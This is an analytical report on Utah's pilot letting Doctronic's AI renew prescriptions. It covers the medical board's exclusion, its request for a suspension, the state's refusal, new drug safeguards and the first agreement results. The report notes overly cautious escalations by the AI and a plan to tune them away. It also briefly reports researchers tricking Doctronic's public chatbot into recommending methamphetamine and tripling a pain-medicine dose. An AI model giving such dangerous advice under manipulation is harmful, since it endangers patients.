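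The Office does publish the names of some advisers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* currently lists 21 people, 12 of them with medical or osteopathic degrees. The others include a pharmacist, a physician assistant, a nurse, lawyers, a state legislator and a partner in an investment firm. They advise, while the Office "makes every decision about whether a pilot goes forward". Boyd's slides for the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, name 12 of the same people. Some of the advisers may have looked at Doctronic's proposal, but neither source connects anyone to the pre-launch review.

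Independent pharmacists and the state reviewed the pilot's formulary, or list of medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes regulators, pharmacists, clinicians and the company building each pilot's formulary together. Neither source names the people involved or explains who made the final decision on a disputed drug.

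This review mattered because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its May memorandum on access to patients' records, named formulary design as one of four considerations that mitigate the risk of renewing prescriptions without the full record. The Office later removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Either the original reviewers did not object to these drugs, or they objected and the state kept them anyway. The removals suggest that more clinical scrutiny could have improved the review, though two drugs out of about 190 do not show that it was careless.

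The contract doesn't show which safeguards came from the reviewers and which from Doctronic. It also sets no minimum agreement rate for the AI, which is surprising after a rigorous clinical review. Perhaps the reviewers never asked for one, or the Office expected to set it later. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the system was running.

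A practising family doctor would probably also have asked how the patient's usual doctor finds out about a renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Doctronic sends renewal data to Surescripts, the prescribing network, which updates the medication history in any connected record system, but it does not alert the primary care provider. An updated medication history seems a weak substitute for the two-week report that telehealth law still requires, though Doctronic might argue that it is enough.

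### Why the state left the board out

The state's January release, its April reply and the Office's FAQ give no reason for leaving the board out. Steinagel and Boyd came closest in April, when they described the outside specialists the Office had used, noted that the board is advisory, and wrote that they looked forward to involving it "more" in vetting and oversight. These points do not explain the decision. Because the board is advisory, the state did not need its consent, but it could still have asked for its advice.

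In the frequently asked questions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the licensing boards' role "substantial". As an example, it says the Medical Licensing Board raised concerns about the prescribing pilots and the Office met with the board to work through them. The concerns and the meeting both came after Doctronic's launch.

The law suggests an explanation for the board's exclusion, though the state has not adopted it. The Office had to consult the Division but not the board, so whether the board heard about the contract depended largely on the Division. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the Office must also "consult with businesses and other stakeholders in the state" about potential regulatory proposals. A medical board is surely a stakeholder in medical AI, but the state could say that a contract with one company is not a regulatory proposal.

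Doctronic noted in its application that Utah had passed legislation to let nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants prescribe. The board may comment to legislators on such bills, but the Doctronic agreement was a contract and required no new bill.

Doctronic's description of the work may also have contributed to the board's exclusion. The company argued in its application that a routine refill is a "lower risk patient encounter" and should therefore face "lower regulatory scrutiny". Officials who accepted that view might have thought a few specialist reviewers were enough without a full medical board. This is an inference from the application's wording, and the Office did think the pilot needed some medical review.

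Confidentiality is a more practical possible explanation. The contract requires the Office to treat Doctronic's application as a protected record, and the board generally meets in public. But the Office had outside medical professionals review the pilot, and it could have approached a few board members on the same terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page now warns companies that the Office may share their applications with licensing boards. Confidentiality also can't explain the silence after October, because the Division could have told the board that a signed agreement existed without handing over the application.

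The Division had an easy opportunity to do so when the board met on 20 November 2025, 27 days after Steinagel signed and a few weeks before the service opened. Larry Marx, the Division's licensing administrator, was there. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a session spent almost entirely on one doctor's hearing and do not mention AI or Doctronic. The minutes do not list Steinagel among those present, and Marx may not have known about the contract.

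The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2025) for its next meeting, on 15 January, went online on 17 December, around the time patients could first use the service. It listed two discussion items, a conference and a letter from a foundation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The state announced the pilot nine days before the meeting, so members may well have raised it there, but the agenda shows that the Division had not scheduled a briefing when the pilot went live.

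The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May record that board members Craig Davis and Jonathan Olsen were concerned about how the state had launched the pilot and asked the Office to communicate with the board while reviewing and testing such programmes. In June, board member James Sutton, a physician assistant, said the focus had started as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". An earlier meeting with the board might have satisfied Davis and Olsen, but answering Sutton's objection would have required the state to hear from the board before deciding whether to allow AI renewals at all.

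### The board's meeting with Boyd on 19 March

The board's first scheduled discussion of the pilot was on 19 March, 72 days after the announcement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for that meeting, posted online a month beforehand, lists "AI Office – Doctronic" as one of two discussion items, after six interviews with clinicians on probation. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Boyd attended with Bronson, the Office's head of policy and regulation.

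In the state's April reply, Steinagel and Boyd wrote that Boyd had told the board about the medical professionals who reviewed the pilot and had explained that the agreement included safety measures designed to replicate the standard of care. These included the physician's approval of every renewal in Phase 1. They gave this account a month after Boyd's remarks, in a letter defending the pilot. The minutes carry timestamps for an audio recording, and the recording would be better evidence of what Boyd said and how members responded.

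Smith remembered the state's message differently. In Smith's account to Perrone, the message was "essentially" that the pilot was going ahead and that the board had no say in it. Smith made clear that this was a personal view and not the board's. The word "essentially" suggests a paraphrase, and the story does not identify who told the board this or when. The March meeting is a plausible occasion, but Smith could equally have meant the emails the two sides exchanged or the state's refusal in April to suspend the pilot. (Perrone's story dates the board's letter asking for a suspension to March, but the letter itself bears the date 20 April.)

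The two accounts are compatible. In April, Steinagel and Boyd wrote that they had already explained that they wanted the board to review the pilot's data with them, comment on future healthcare proposals and find specialists to assess particular applications. They did not say whether Boyd had made this offer at the meeting or by email. The offer would have given the board more information and some influence over later pilots, but no say in whether Doctronic's should continue.

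## April 2026: the board asks for a halt and the state refuses

Boyd had visited the board in March, but on Monday 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Steinagel and Boyd refused in a reply dated the next day, which Boyd signed electronically at 9:18 that evening.

The board's letter is dated 20 April, and Steinagel and Boyd's reply confirms that date, but some news reports gave other dates. Perrone dated it to March, perhaps confusing it with the board's meeting that month. Deseret News (2026) reported on Monday 27 April that the board had sent it on Friday, which would be three days after the state answered it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) described the signatories as 11 doctors, but three of them are physician assistants.

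### The letter and its three arguments

The letter is just over 300 words long. Alan Smith signed it as chair and Craig Davis as vice-chair, along with six other physicians: Nicole Clark, William Hamilton, Greg Hobson, Jonathan Olsen, Stephen Voss and Susan Wiet. The board's three physician assistants, Marie Cherrington, Shaun Curran and James Sutton, signed too. The members who did not sign were Spencer Pierson, a physician, and the two members of the public, Rachel MacKay and Grant Madsen.

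The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for a pause "pending further discussion" but did not ask the state to cancel the programme. It wrote that it supported the legislature's mandate to explore AI and looked forward to working with the Office on safe uses in medicine.

The board argued that a licensed practitioner must reassess the patient at each renewal, and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on the wrong treatment. It also argued that the state had put patients at risk by not consulting the board, whose members had the experience to foresee the consequences of what "may seem like an innocuous task". It wrote that people with medical backgrounds must review every such proposal before it starts, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden this obligation.

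The members left out details that might have helped their case. They did not name a drug, describe a case of harm or mention the pilot's three phases, although their objection was strongest against the last phase. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, members had been more specific with Boyd in March, when they questioned particular medicines on the list, asked who would be liable for a mistake and compared the pilot to practising medicine without a licence. Smith said then, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths."

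The letter also left out recent security research. About a month earlier, Axios reported, AI security researchers had announced that they had tricked Doctronic's system into recommending methamphetamine as a treatment and tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine. They said flaws persisted after they alerted the company. The researchers used Doctronic's public chatbot, and Utah's version has some separate safeguards, so the result does not show that the same tricks would work on a renewal. The research would still have given the board a concrete reason to ask for a pause.

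### Physician review and what happens when it ends

Steinagel and Boyd responded to the clinical argument mainly by saying that the pilot was still in Phase 1, so a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's reply that the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care" and that they would not suspend it "at this time".

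This is a good but incomplete answer to the risk that patients faced in April. The board objected to renewals without a clinician's decision, and in Phase 1 a clinician made the decision. But the physician mostly works from information that the AI has collected. Steinagel and Boyd wrote that reviewers analyse each disagreement between the AI and the physician and rate its risk with "an established academic scoring procedure", which they did not name. That procedure cannot catch a mistake that the AI and the physician both make, such as missing an ulcer that the patient never mentioned. Smith made a similar point at the board's May meeting, saying that the AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it gets and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose.

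Some of the safeguards in the reply apply in every phase. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. A physician must also evaluate patients "at regular intervals", in person or by telehealth, though Steinagel and Boyd did not say how often. These limits keep the AI away from some of the riskiest prescribing, but they do less to address the board's worry that patients will stay on a drug that no longer suits them, because the AI may still renew an unchanged prescription.

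The state relies on escalation to address that problem, which depends largely on the AI recognising that a case needs a physician. Steinagel and Boyd wrote that the AI's assessment "mirrors human clinical decision-making", wording close to that in Doctronic's own application, but cited no pilot results to support this.

A department spokesperson told MedPage Today, a medical news site, that in later phases the department expected the AI to "work autonomously, with some level of physician interaction or review" (*Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'*, 2026). Officials had also told KUTV, a local television station, that there was no autonomous prescribing. That was true of Phase 1, but the department was already planning to change it.

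Physician review in Phase 1 doesn't resolve an objection to Phase 3, when most renewals will go out without that review. For the later phases, the state cited its condition of "consistent safety", but neither the reply nor the contract gives a figure for it.

Whether any figure could satisfy the board depends on how its letter is read. If the board meant that only a licensed person may properly decide on a renewal, good results from Phase 1 are irrelevant and Phase 3 should never start. If it meant that someone or something must reliably catch side effects and interactions, the pilot could in principle show that the AI does. The board called refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", which supports the first reading. But it justified this on grounds of safety and wanted to keep working on AI in medicine, so the second reading seems more likely.

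Steinagel and Boyd also cited the Office's "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. But the Office decides what counts as a missed benchmark, so Steinagel and Boyd were asking the board to trust the judgement of the officials who had left it out.

Phase 2 was probably not imminent. The spokesperson told MedPage Today that physicians had to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which supports the stricter accounts of Phase 1. Deseret News relayed a report from Telehealth.org that the system had not yet reached that number in all nine classes. A pause in April would therefore have prevented few immediate harms and delayed the data that both sides needed. But the burden would have been fairly small, since patients could have gone back to renewing through their own doctors for a month or two.

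As a compromise, the state could have kept Phase 1 running and promised not to start Phase 2 until it had heard from the board. This would have addressed much of the clinical objection without interrupting anyone's renewals, and the Office could have ordered it under its power to add safeguards. Neither side proposed it in its letter.

### Other clinicians' review and the board's complaint

The board combined two claims about consultation, and the state answered only the claim that people with medical backgrounds should review a proposal before it starts. Steinagel and Boyd replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. If that review was as rigorous as they said, the board was wrong to write that the state had overridden this obligation.

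The board had also complained that the state did not consult it, and a review by other clinicians does not address that complaint. The board's members are named public appointees who meet in public and help the Division discipline prescribers, whereas the state's reviewers were anonymous. KUER asked the department what the reviewers had concluded overall and received no immediate response. Their conclusion matters because a reviewer can suggest many safeguards and still think the programme should not go ahead.

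The state had a stronger case on the law. The department told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board, and Steinagel and Boyd reminded members that their role was advisory. The board, however, had argued that leaving it out was unsafe, not that it had a legal right to be consulted.

### The accusation about money

The accusation about "financial motivations" was the weakest part of the letter. The board did not say whose motives it meant and offered no evidence. Steinagel and Boyd took it as a charge against the state. They replied that neither the state nor the department had any motive other than finding the best public policy, and that the state does not promote private companies or have any interest in their financial results.

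The contract gives the state no share of Doctronic's revenue, so the denial of a direct financial stake seems right. The statement about promotion is harder to accept, even without a financial stake, because the department announced a "partnership" and the Office has a duty to encourage AI in Utah.

If the board meant Doctronic, the reply did not address the point. The company has a commercial interest in reaching Phase 3, when each renewal will take much less of a physician's time. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that flaws in Doctronic's data collection raised worries about whether profit was outweighing other concerns.

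Doctors also have interests at stake. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template is the basis for many state bills to license AI medical services, later told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. He gave no more evidence for this than the board had given for its accusation.

### The footnote about open meetings

In a footnote, Steinagel and Boyd questioned whether the board could properly send such a letter. They wrote that letters and recommendations of this type "may only come out of public meetings", and argued that doing business elsewhere sidestepped the intent of Utah's open-meetings law.

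Utah's *Open and Public Meetings Act* requires a public body to give at least 24 hours' notice of a meeting, publish an agenda, and keep minutes and a recording. The public may attend unless the body closes the meeting for one of a limited set of reasons. The body may not take final action on a topic that was not on the agenda, except in an emergency.

The Act covers an advisory body if a statute or similar measure created it, it uses tax money, and it has authority to make decisions about public business. The board sets passing scores for examinations, although one could argue that it makes too few decisions to meet this definition. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Open & Public Meetings* page lists advisory bodies among those the Act covers, and the board already publishes agendas and minutes.

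It is less clear that the letter broke the Act. The footnote cites only section 52-4-102, which declares that the state's agencies should act and deliberate openly. That section sets out a policy, and the more specific rules do not fit the letter well:

- A "meeting" is a gathering of a quorum that someone with the authority to do so has convened for public business. Eleven people could sign a letter without ever holding one.
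- A quorum may not act together outside a meeting to "predetermine" an action that the body will take at a meeting. The 11 signatories were more than the eight needed for a quorum, but nothing in the letter suggests that they were preparing for a vote.
- Members may send one another electronic messages when the board is not meeting.

Whether the members broke any of these rules depends on how they drafted the letter, which neither side explained.

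The footnote is more persuasive about whose recommendation it was. A board normally decides by voting at a meeting, where the public can listen and dissenting members can explain themselves. The 11 members instead presented their view as "the strong recommendation of the Utah Medical Licensing Board". They could have signed as individuals, or the board could have met. Its next scheduled meeting was on 21 May, according to the March agenda (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), but the Act requires only a day's notice for an extra meeting, and less in an emergency if most members approve.

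The practical stakes were low. A court can void a final action that breaches certain sections of the Act, but section 52-4-102 is not one of them. The Utah State Legislature's *Open and Public Meetings Act* (2026), a training summary for legislators, mentions a criminal penalty only for violating the rules on closed meetings. Voiding the letter would have achieved nothing, because the state was free to reject the recommendation and had already done so. Steinagel and Boyd answered the board's arguments and did not give the footnote as a reason for refusing.

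The Act probably does not apply to the Office's private consultations with individual clinicians. The state could therefore insist that the board deliberate in public while keeping the names and conclusions of the state's own reviewers private.

### The board's vote on 21 May

The board dealt with most of the problem a month later by ratifying the letter at its 21 May meeting, which Margaret Busse, Steinagel and Boyd attended. Robert Wing, an assistant attorney general, went through the Act and its exception for emergencies. Sutton asked whether the board could introduce the letter and vote on it that day. According to the Utah Medical Board minutes, Hamilton moved to ratify the letter and enter it into the record, Olsen seconded the motion, and it passed unanimously.

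MacKay and Madsen were both there and afterwards told the board why they had not signed the letter. The minutes do not record their reasons or why the vote was unanimous. They may have changed their minds, or seen the motion mainly as a way to put the letter on the record. On its plain terms, though, the vote turned a request from 11 members into a formal board recommendation.

The vote itself had a procedural weakness. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *2nd Agenda* (2026), which went online nine days before the meeting, listed an "AI Office Discussion" but not the letter. The Act requires an agenda to identify topics with "reasonable specificity", so someone could have argued that the public had no warning of a vote on suspending the pilot. The usual 90-day deadline for a lawsuit passed on 19 August. The minutes record no objection from Wing or the department's leaders.

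Some of the members who supported the letter were fairly positive about AI. Hamilton told the meeting that integrating AI into medicine was welcome but that the state's way of doing it was concerning. Clark, who teaches medical residents, thought AI could help them if they used it in a balanced way. Davis still had concerns and described what information would ease them. Sutton added that many people at a recent Federation of State Medical Boards conference shared the board's view of Doctronic.

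The state did not suspend the pilot after this vote either. At the same meeting, the board voted unanimously for a joint session with the Office on how to regulate AI pilots safely, and it then focused on that question. The Utah Medical Board minutes for that session, on 18 June, record no vote on a halt. A September agenda from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) lists an update from an AI working group but no item on suspension.

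### What the state offered instead of a pause

Instead of agreeing to a pause, Steinagel and Boyd again invited the board to review the pilot's data, comment on proposals the Office was already vetting and suggest specialists, and they offered to send Office staff to board meetings regularly. The data would include how often the AI escalated requests and how often it agreed with physicians. Separately, officials told KUTV that the state would include the board in any future expansion of the programme, according to MedPage Today. The officials did not say whether moving Doctronic into Phase 2 would count as an expansion.

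The invitation to comment on proposals came closest to what the board wanted, because members would see a product before patients used it. But in later slides for the board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. The board meets roughly every two months and spends much of each meeting interviewing clinicians on probation, so it could hardly have examined 40 proposals closely without extra meetings or a smaller group to review them.

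The offer to share data was useful for the decision about Phase 2, but agreement rates would show only how often the AI and Doctronic's physicians reached the same conclusion from the same information, not what happened to patients afterwards. None of the offers required the state to wait for the board's opinion or to explain any disagreement with it.

### Reactions from the department, Doctronic and Utah's doctors

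The department was blunter with reporters than Steinagel and Boyd had been with the board, telling KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" about how the pilot worked. This was partly right, since the board had misdated the agreement and had not mentioned the physicians who were checking every renewal. But its objection to unsupervised renewals was not a misperception, because the department itself expected the AI to work autonomously later.

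Doctronic said in a statement that it was "participating in the process as designed", with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase and staying involved throughout. *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (Axios and Cabrera, 2026) attributed the statement to Matt Pavelle. The statement did not address the complaint about consultation, though consulting the board was the state's job, not the company's.

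Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quoted a recent blog post by Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder. They argued that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because 125,000 people die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed. They added that the company would "earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should".

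The board had not weighed the real harm of delayed renewals. In a Washington Post column quoted by Deseret News, emergency physician Leana Wen described patients who struggle to reach a doctor's office and end up without medicine for diabetes or high blood pressure. But people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects. Doctronic's argument depends on how many of the 125,000 were waiting for a renewal, and the quoted passages do not give that number.

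The Utah Medical Association objected more strongly than the board. Its chief executive, Michelle McOmber, told MedPage Today that the programme was "completely inappropriate for a number of reasons". McOmber worried that a renewed drug might interact with the patient's other medicines, that patients' records might not be secure, and that the original prescriber could be liable for a renewal they had never seen.

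The last worry seems misplaced, because the renewal names a Doctronic physician, not the patient's own doctor. McOmber's broader question about who is liable was fair, given the disclaimer in Doctronic's terms of service.

Aaron told KUER that the board had "a lot of valid concerns" and that the state should suspend the programme and redesign it. Unlike the board, Aaron also argued that if the pilot's methods were poor, its data would be unreliable, and the state might expose patients to risk without learning whether the AI is safe. That objection applies even in Phase 1, because a physician who stops a bad renewal protects the patient without fixing the study's design.

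## May 2026: new safeguards and the first results

In a memorandum of 6 May, fifteen days after the state refused to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changes that partly met the board's clinical objections. It proposed tighter rules for several medicines and considered whether Doctronic's AI should have to see a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. It also objected to parts of Doctronic's terms of service. Later that month, the state released results from the pilot's first five months.

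### The gap in a pharmacy record

The AI checks each request against Surescripts, which holds a history of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed to the patient. An electronic health record from the patient's regular clinic may contain much more. The Office's examples included blood tests of kidney, liver and thyroid function, trends in blood pressure, allergies, and notes from specialists. Any of these could change a renewal decision, as could a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant, or a pregnancy in a patient who takes a drug that can cause birth defects.

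The Office also noted that a doctor might stop a medicine at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. Doctronic's Surescripts check looks for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, so it could miss a medicine that a doctor had stopped. The AI would then depend on the patient to mention that the medicine had been stopped.

The Office defended the pilot by arguing that ordinary prescribing often has the same gap. Emergency departments, urgent-care clinics and telehealth companies frequently prescribe without a full record. A primary-care doctor covering for a colleague may work through renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. The Office acknowledged that precise national data on this are limited. Most states also let pharmacists refill a long-term medicine when they cannot reach the prescriber. Utah's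 rule allows a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. In the Office's view, requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a standard that several conventional services do not meet.

The Office did not treat this as a complete answer. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, whereas Doctronic's AI only exchanges text with them. The Office also wrote that a patient's history is most informative in chronic disease, because kidney function, blood pressure and mood can change while the prescription stays the same. Doctronic's pilot deals mainly with long-term medicines, so the missing information matters most in the kind of care it provides. The Office had now set out much of the clinical case for the board's concerns, in more detail than the board had. Weeks earlier, the department it belongs to had told KUER that those concerns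 appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions".

### Why the Office chose the middle option

The Office considered three options. Under the strictest, Option A, the AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, after which Doctronic would keep its own record. Option C would have left the pilot as it was.

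The Office recommended Option B, which requires Doctronic to suggest, on the patient's first or second visit to the platform, that they share records or book the free appointment. The patient may refuse both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic must record the reason, such as having no previous doctor or wanting privacy.

One objection to Option A was that it would shut out people without a regular doctor. The Office cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular doctor, and national estimates ranging from 9.7% to about 25%. But those people could still have gained access through the free appointment. Only patients who had no retrievable record and also turned down a free appointment would have lost access, and the Office did not estimate how many there would be.

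The Office also argued that Option A would add little safety because the formulary already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and a physician reviews every renewal in Phase 1. Neither point is very strong. The formulary included levothyroxine, which requires blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic had pointed out. Later in the same memorandum, the Office asked for current laboratory results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners. Phase 1 is also temporary, so a physician will not always be there to ask for a kidney test.

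The Office's argument about research was better. It wrote that nobody could yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are for real patients, partly because people who choose the service may differ from those who do not. Keeping the service open would produce some of the missing evidence, and the recorded refusals would show why patients' records are hard to share.

Option B is fairly easy to defend while physicians check everything. The Office could have adopted it for Phase 1 and required Option A for Phase 3. That would have kept access open during the early research and closed the gap before most of the human review ended. The memorandum does not discuss this possibility.

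### New rules for blood thinners, steroids and other drugs

The Office linked its proposals on individual drugs to public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards. The members had raised concerns about drugs for irregular heartbeats, about bleeding from blood thinners, and about corticosteroids and diuretics when records are incomplete. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy's agenda for 24 February listed Doctronic for discussion, more than three weeks before Boyd met the medical board. Neither board could order a change to the formulary, but criticism from their members evidently influenced it.

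After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed the following:

- The AI would stop renewing flecainide and, on the same reasoning, other drugs for irregular heartbeats.
- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, including symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain. It would also ask about newly started aspirin or similar painkillers and about recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90 to recheck kidney function and the need for the drug, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before releasing a renewal.
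- The AI could not renew a short, tapering course of a corticosteroid such as prednisone or methylprednisolone. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first renewal. They would see a physician at day 90 to check their electrolytes and blood pressure.

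These rules would help the hypothetical apixaban patient who has developed a stomach ulcer without knowing it. The new screening includes a direct question about black stools, a common sign of a bleeding ulcer, so she might report the symptom without knowing its cause. If the ulcer had not yet bled, she could truthfully answer "no" to every question, and the first good chance to catch it would be the physician visit at about day 90.

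In its proposals, the Office did not name ticagrelor among the drugs that need screening, although the original formulary put it in the same class of clot-preventing drugs as apixaban. It is also unclear how the laboratory requirement would work with Option B, which lets a patient refuse to share her records. The AI may not release apixaban without current test results, so she would have to supply them some other way or see a physician. For blood thinners, the Office therefore came close to the strict approach it had rejected for the formulary as a whole.

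### Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer

The Office also reviewed Doctronic's public terms of service. It objected most strongly to a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same paragraph, the company denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or from misinterpreting the platform's output. The terms also capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the reported price of $4 per renewal, a patient would have to buy more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

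The Office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists for renewals, and exempt pilot renewals from the cap. It explained that Doctronic was in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure in conventional practice".

That description contrasts with the state's web page for the pilot, which called renewals routine administrative work. The state could no longer easily argue that the AI was just doing paperwork. If a renewal takes clinical judgement, the board was right about the kind of task it is, but it doesn't follow that only a licensed person can exercise that judgement.

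Deleting the clause would not settle who pays an injured patient. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor and member of the Office's advisory network, said it was unclear whether the company behind an AI would be as responsible for mistakes as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts have not settled the question, largely because nobody has brought it to them, she said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic has said that it carries malpractice insurance for the AI. But liability insurance generally pays a patient only if the insured company is liable, and Doctronic's terms denied that it was.

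### Which proposals took effect

The Office wrote only that Doctronic's agreement "should" incorporate the memorandum's proposals. At the Utah Medical Board's meeting on 21 May, Boyd described changes made since the board raised its concerns, but the minutes do not list those changes.

Boyd's slides for the board have more detail. They are undated but probably come from the Utah Medical Board's 18 June session, where Boyd spoke about the same topics, according to the minutes.

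| Proposal of 6 May | Evidence that it took effect |
|---|---|
| Remove flecainide | Strong. The State of Utah slides list one removed drug, and Perrone reported in July that the removals included a drug for irregular heartbeats |
| Remove other drugs for irregular heartbeats | None that identifies a drug |
| Screening, tests and visits for blood thinners, corticosteroids and chlorthalidone | Partial. The slides list "clarification of process on certain drugs" |
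| Encourage patients to share records or see a clinician | Partial. The slides list improved requirements on records and continuity of care |
| Remove the malpractice clause and damages cap | Partial. The slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" |

The slides mention the removal of one drug, while Perrone wrote that "several" had been removed. The two known removals are flecainide and butalbital, and the Office had not discussed butalbital in its memorandum. The slides do not specify whether the entry about "certain drugs" refers to the whole schedule of blood tests and physician visits or to a few extra questions, a difference that matters a great deal to a patient taking apixaban.

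Doctronic revised its *Terms of Service* to treat the "Utah Renewal Service" as a separate service with its own article. In another version, it described the service as "AI-assisted, physician-authorized". Separate terms would let the company keep broad disclaimers for its free chatbot while accepting more responsibility for renewals, which is roughly what the Office wanted. It is unclear from the slides whether Doctronic removed the malpractice clause or the $200 cap. "Physician-authorized" fits Phase 1 well but would be hard to defend in Phase 3, when the physician named on a renewal may never have seen it.

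### The 500-case study

Before May, the state and Doctronic had mainly cited the company's July 2025 study of 500 urgent-care visits, which did not test renewals. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study's results impressed the Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could safely renew prescriptions.

Doctronic has also used the study's 99.2% agreement on treatment plans to promote the pilot on its web page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. On the same page, it tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which was not true of Phase 1.

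### The results for 100 requests

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the data sheet for the state's five-month results on renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was appropriate. Fierce Healthcare reported that a second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

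For 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| AI escalated the request | 28 |

In about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician was ready to approve. Further information might have shown that those renewals were safe, but the AI had not identified the need for it.

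The 97% figure is higher than the 91% figure partly because Doctronic's physicians did a second review only of renewals that the first physician had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 66 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, about six more requests would have had one physician in favour and one against. The 91% figure is therefore the better measure of how often a single physician would accept the AI's recommendation.

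The State of Utah slides also claim that clinicians agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". A fair test would have two physicians independently review the same random set of requests. The second reviews that Fierce Healthcare described covered only disputed cases, which are presumably harder than average. In most of those cases, the second physician disagreed with the first one's request for more information, so physicians do differ over borderline renewals, but these reviews don't provide a general agreement rate to compare with the AI's.

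The denominator for the escalation figures is less clear. Physicians judged 69% of escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. TechTarget applied these percentages to all the cases that the AI escalated to a physician, which would mean about 19 appropriate and nine overly cautious escalations per 100 requests. Fierce Healthcare instead referred to "clinical escalations", which may be a smaller group. A patient can also ask for a physician, for example, or the prescription details may conflict. If the 28% includes such cases, the true numbers are lower than 19 and nine. (Fierce Healthcare also wrote that 69% "of physicians" agreed, but the percentage almost certainly refers to cases.)

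### Caution and the plan to reduce it

The Office was content with the unnecessary escalations. "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," it wrote in the data sheet, according to TechTarget. It added that less caution could eventually improve access to care, but that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious.

Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That would save some patients an unnecessary wait for a physician. It might also make the AI approve some requests that it had rightly escalated, because it presumably can't easily distinguish them from the ones it escalated unnecessarily. Doctronic would need to measure agreement again after any such change, since the 91% figure describes the AI before tuning.

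Mello had warned in March of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive with Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company also hoped to add drugs to the formulary once the system had proved safe. He mentioned injectable diabetes medicines and GLP-1s, a group of drugs for diabetes and weight loss. The five-month results cannot support those additions, because the original list excluded injectables.

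### Who judged the AI, and on what information

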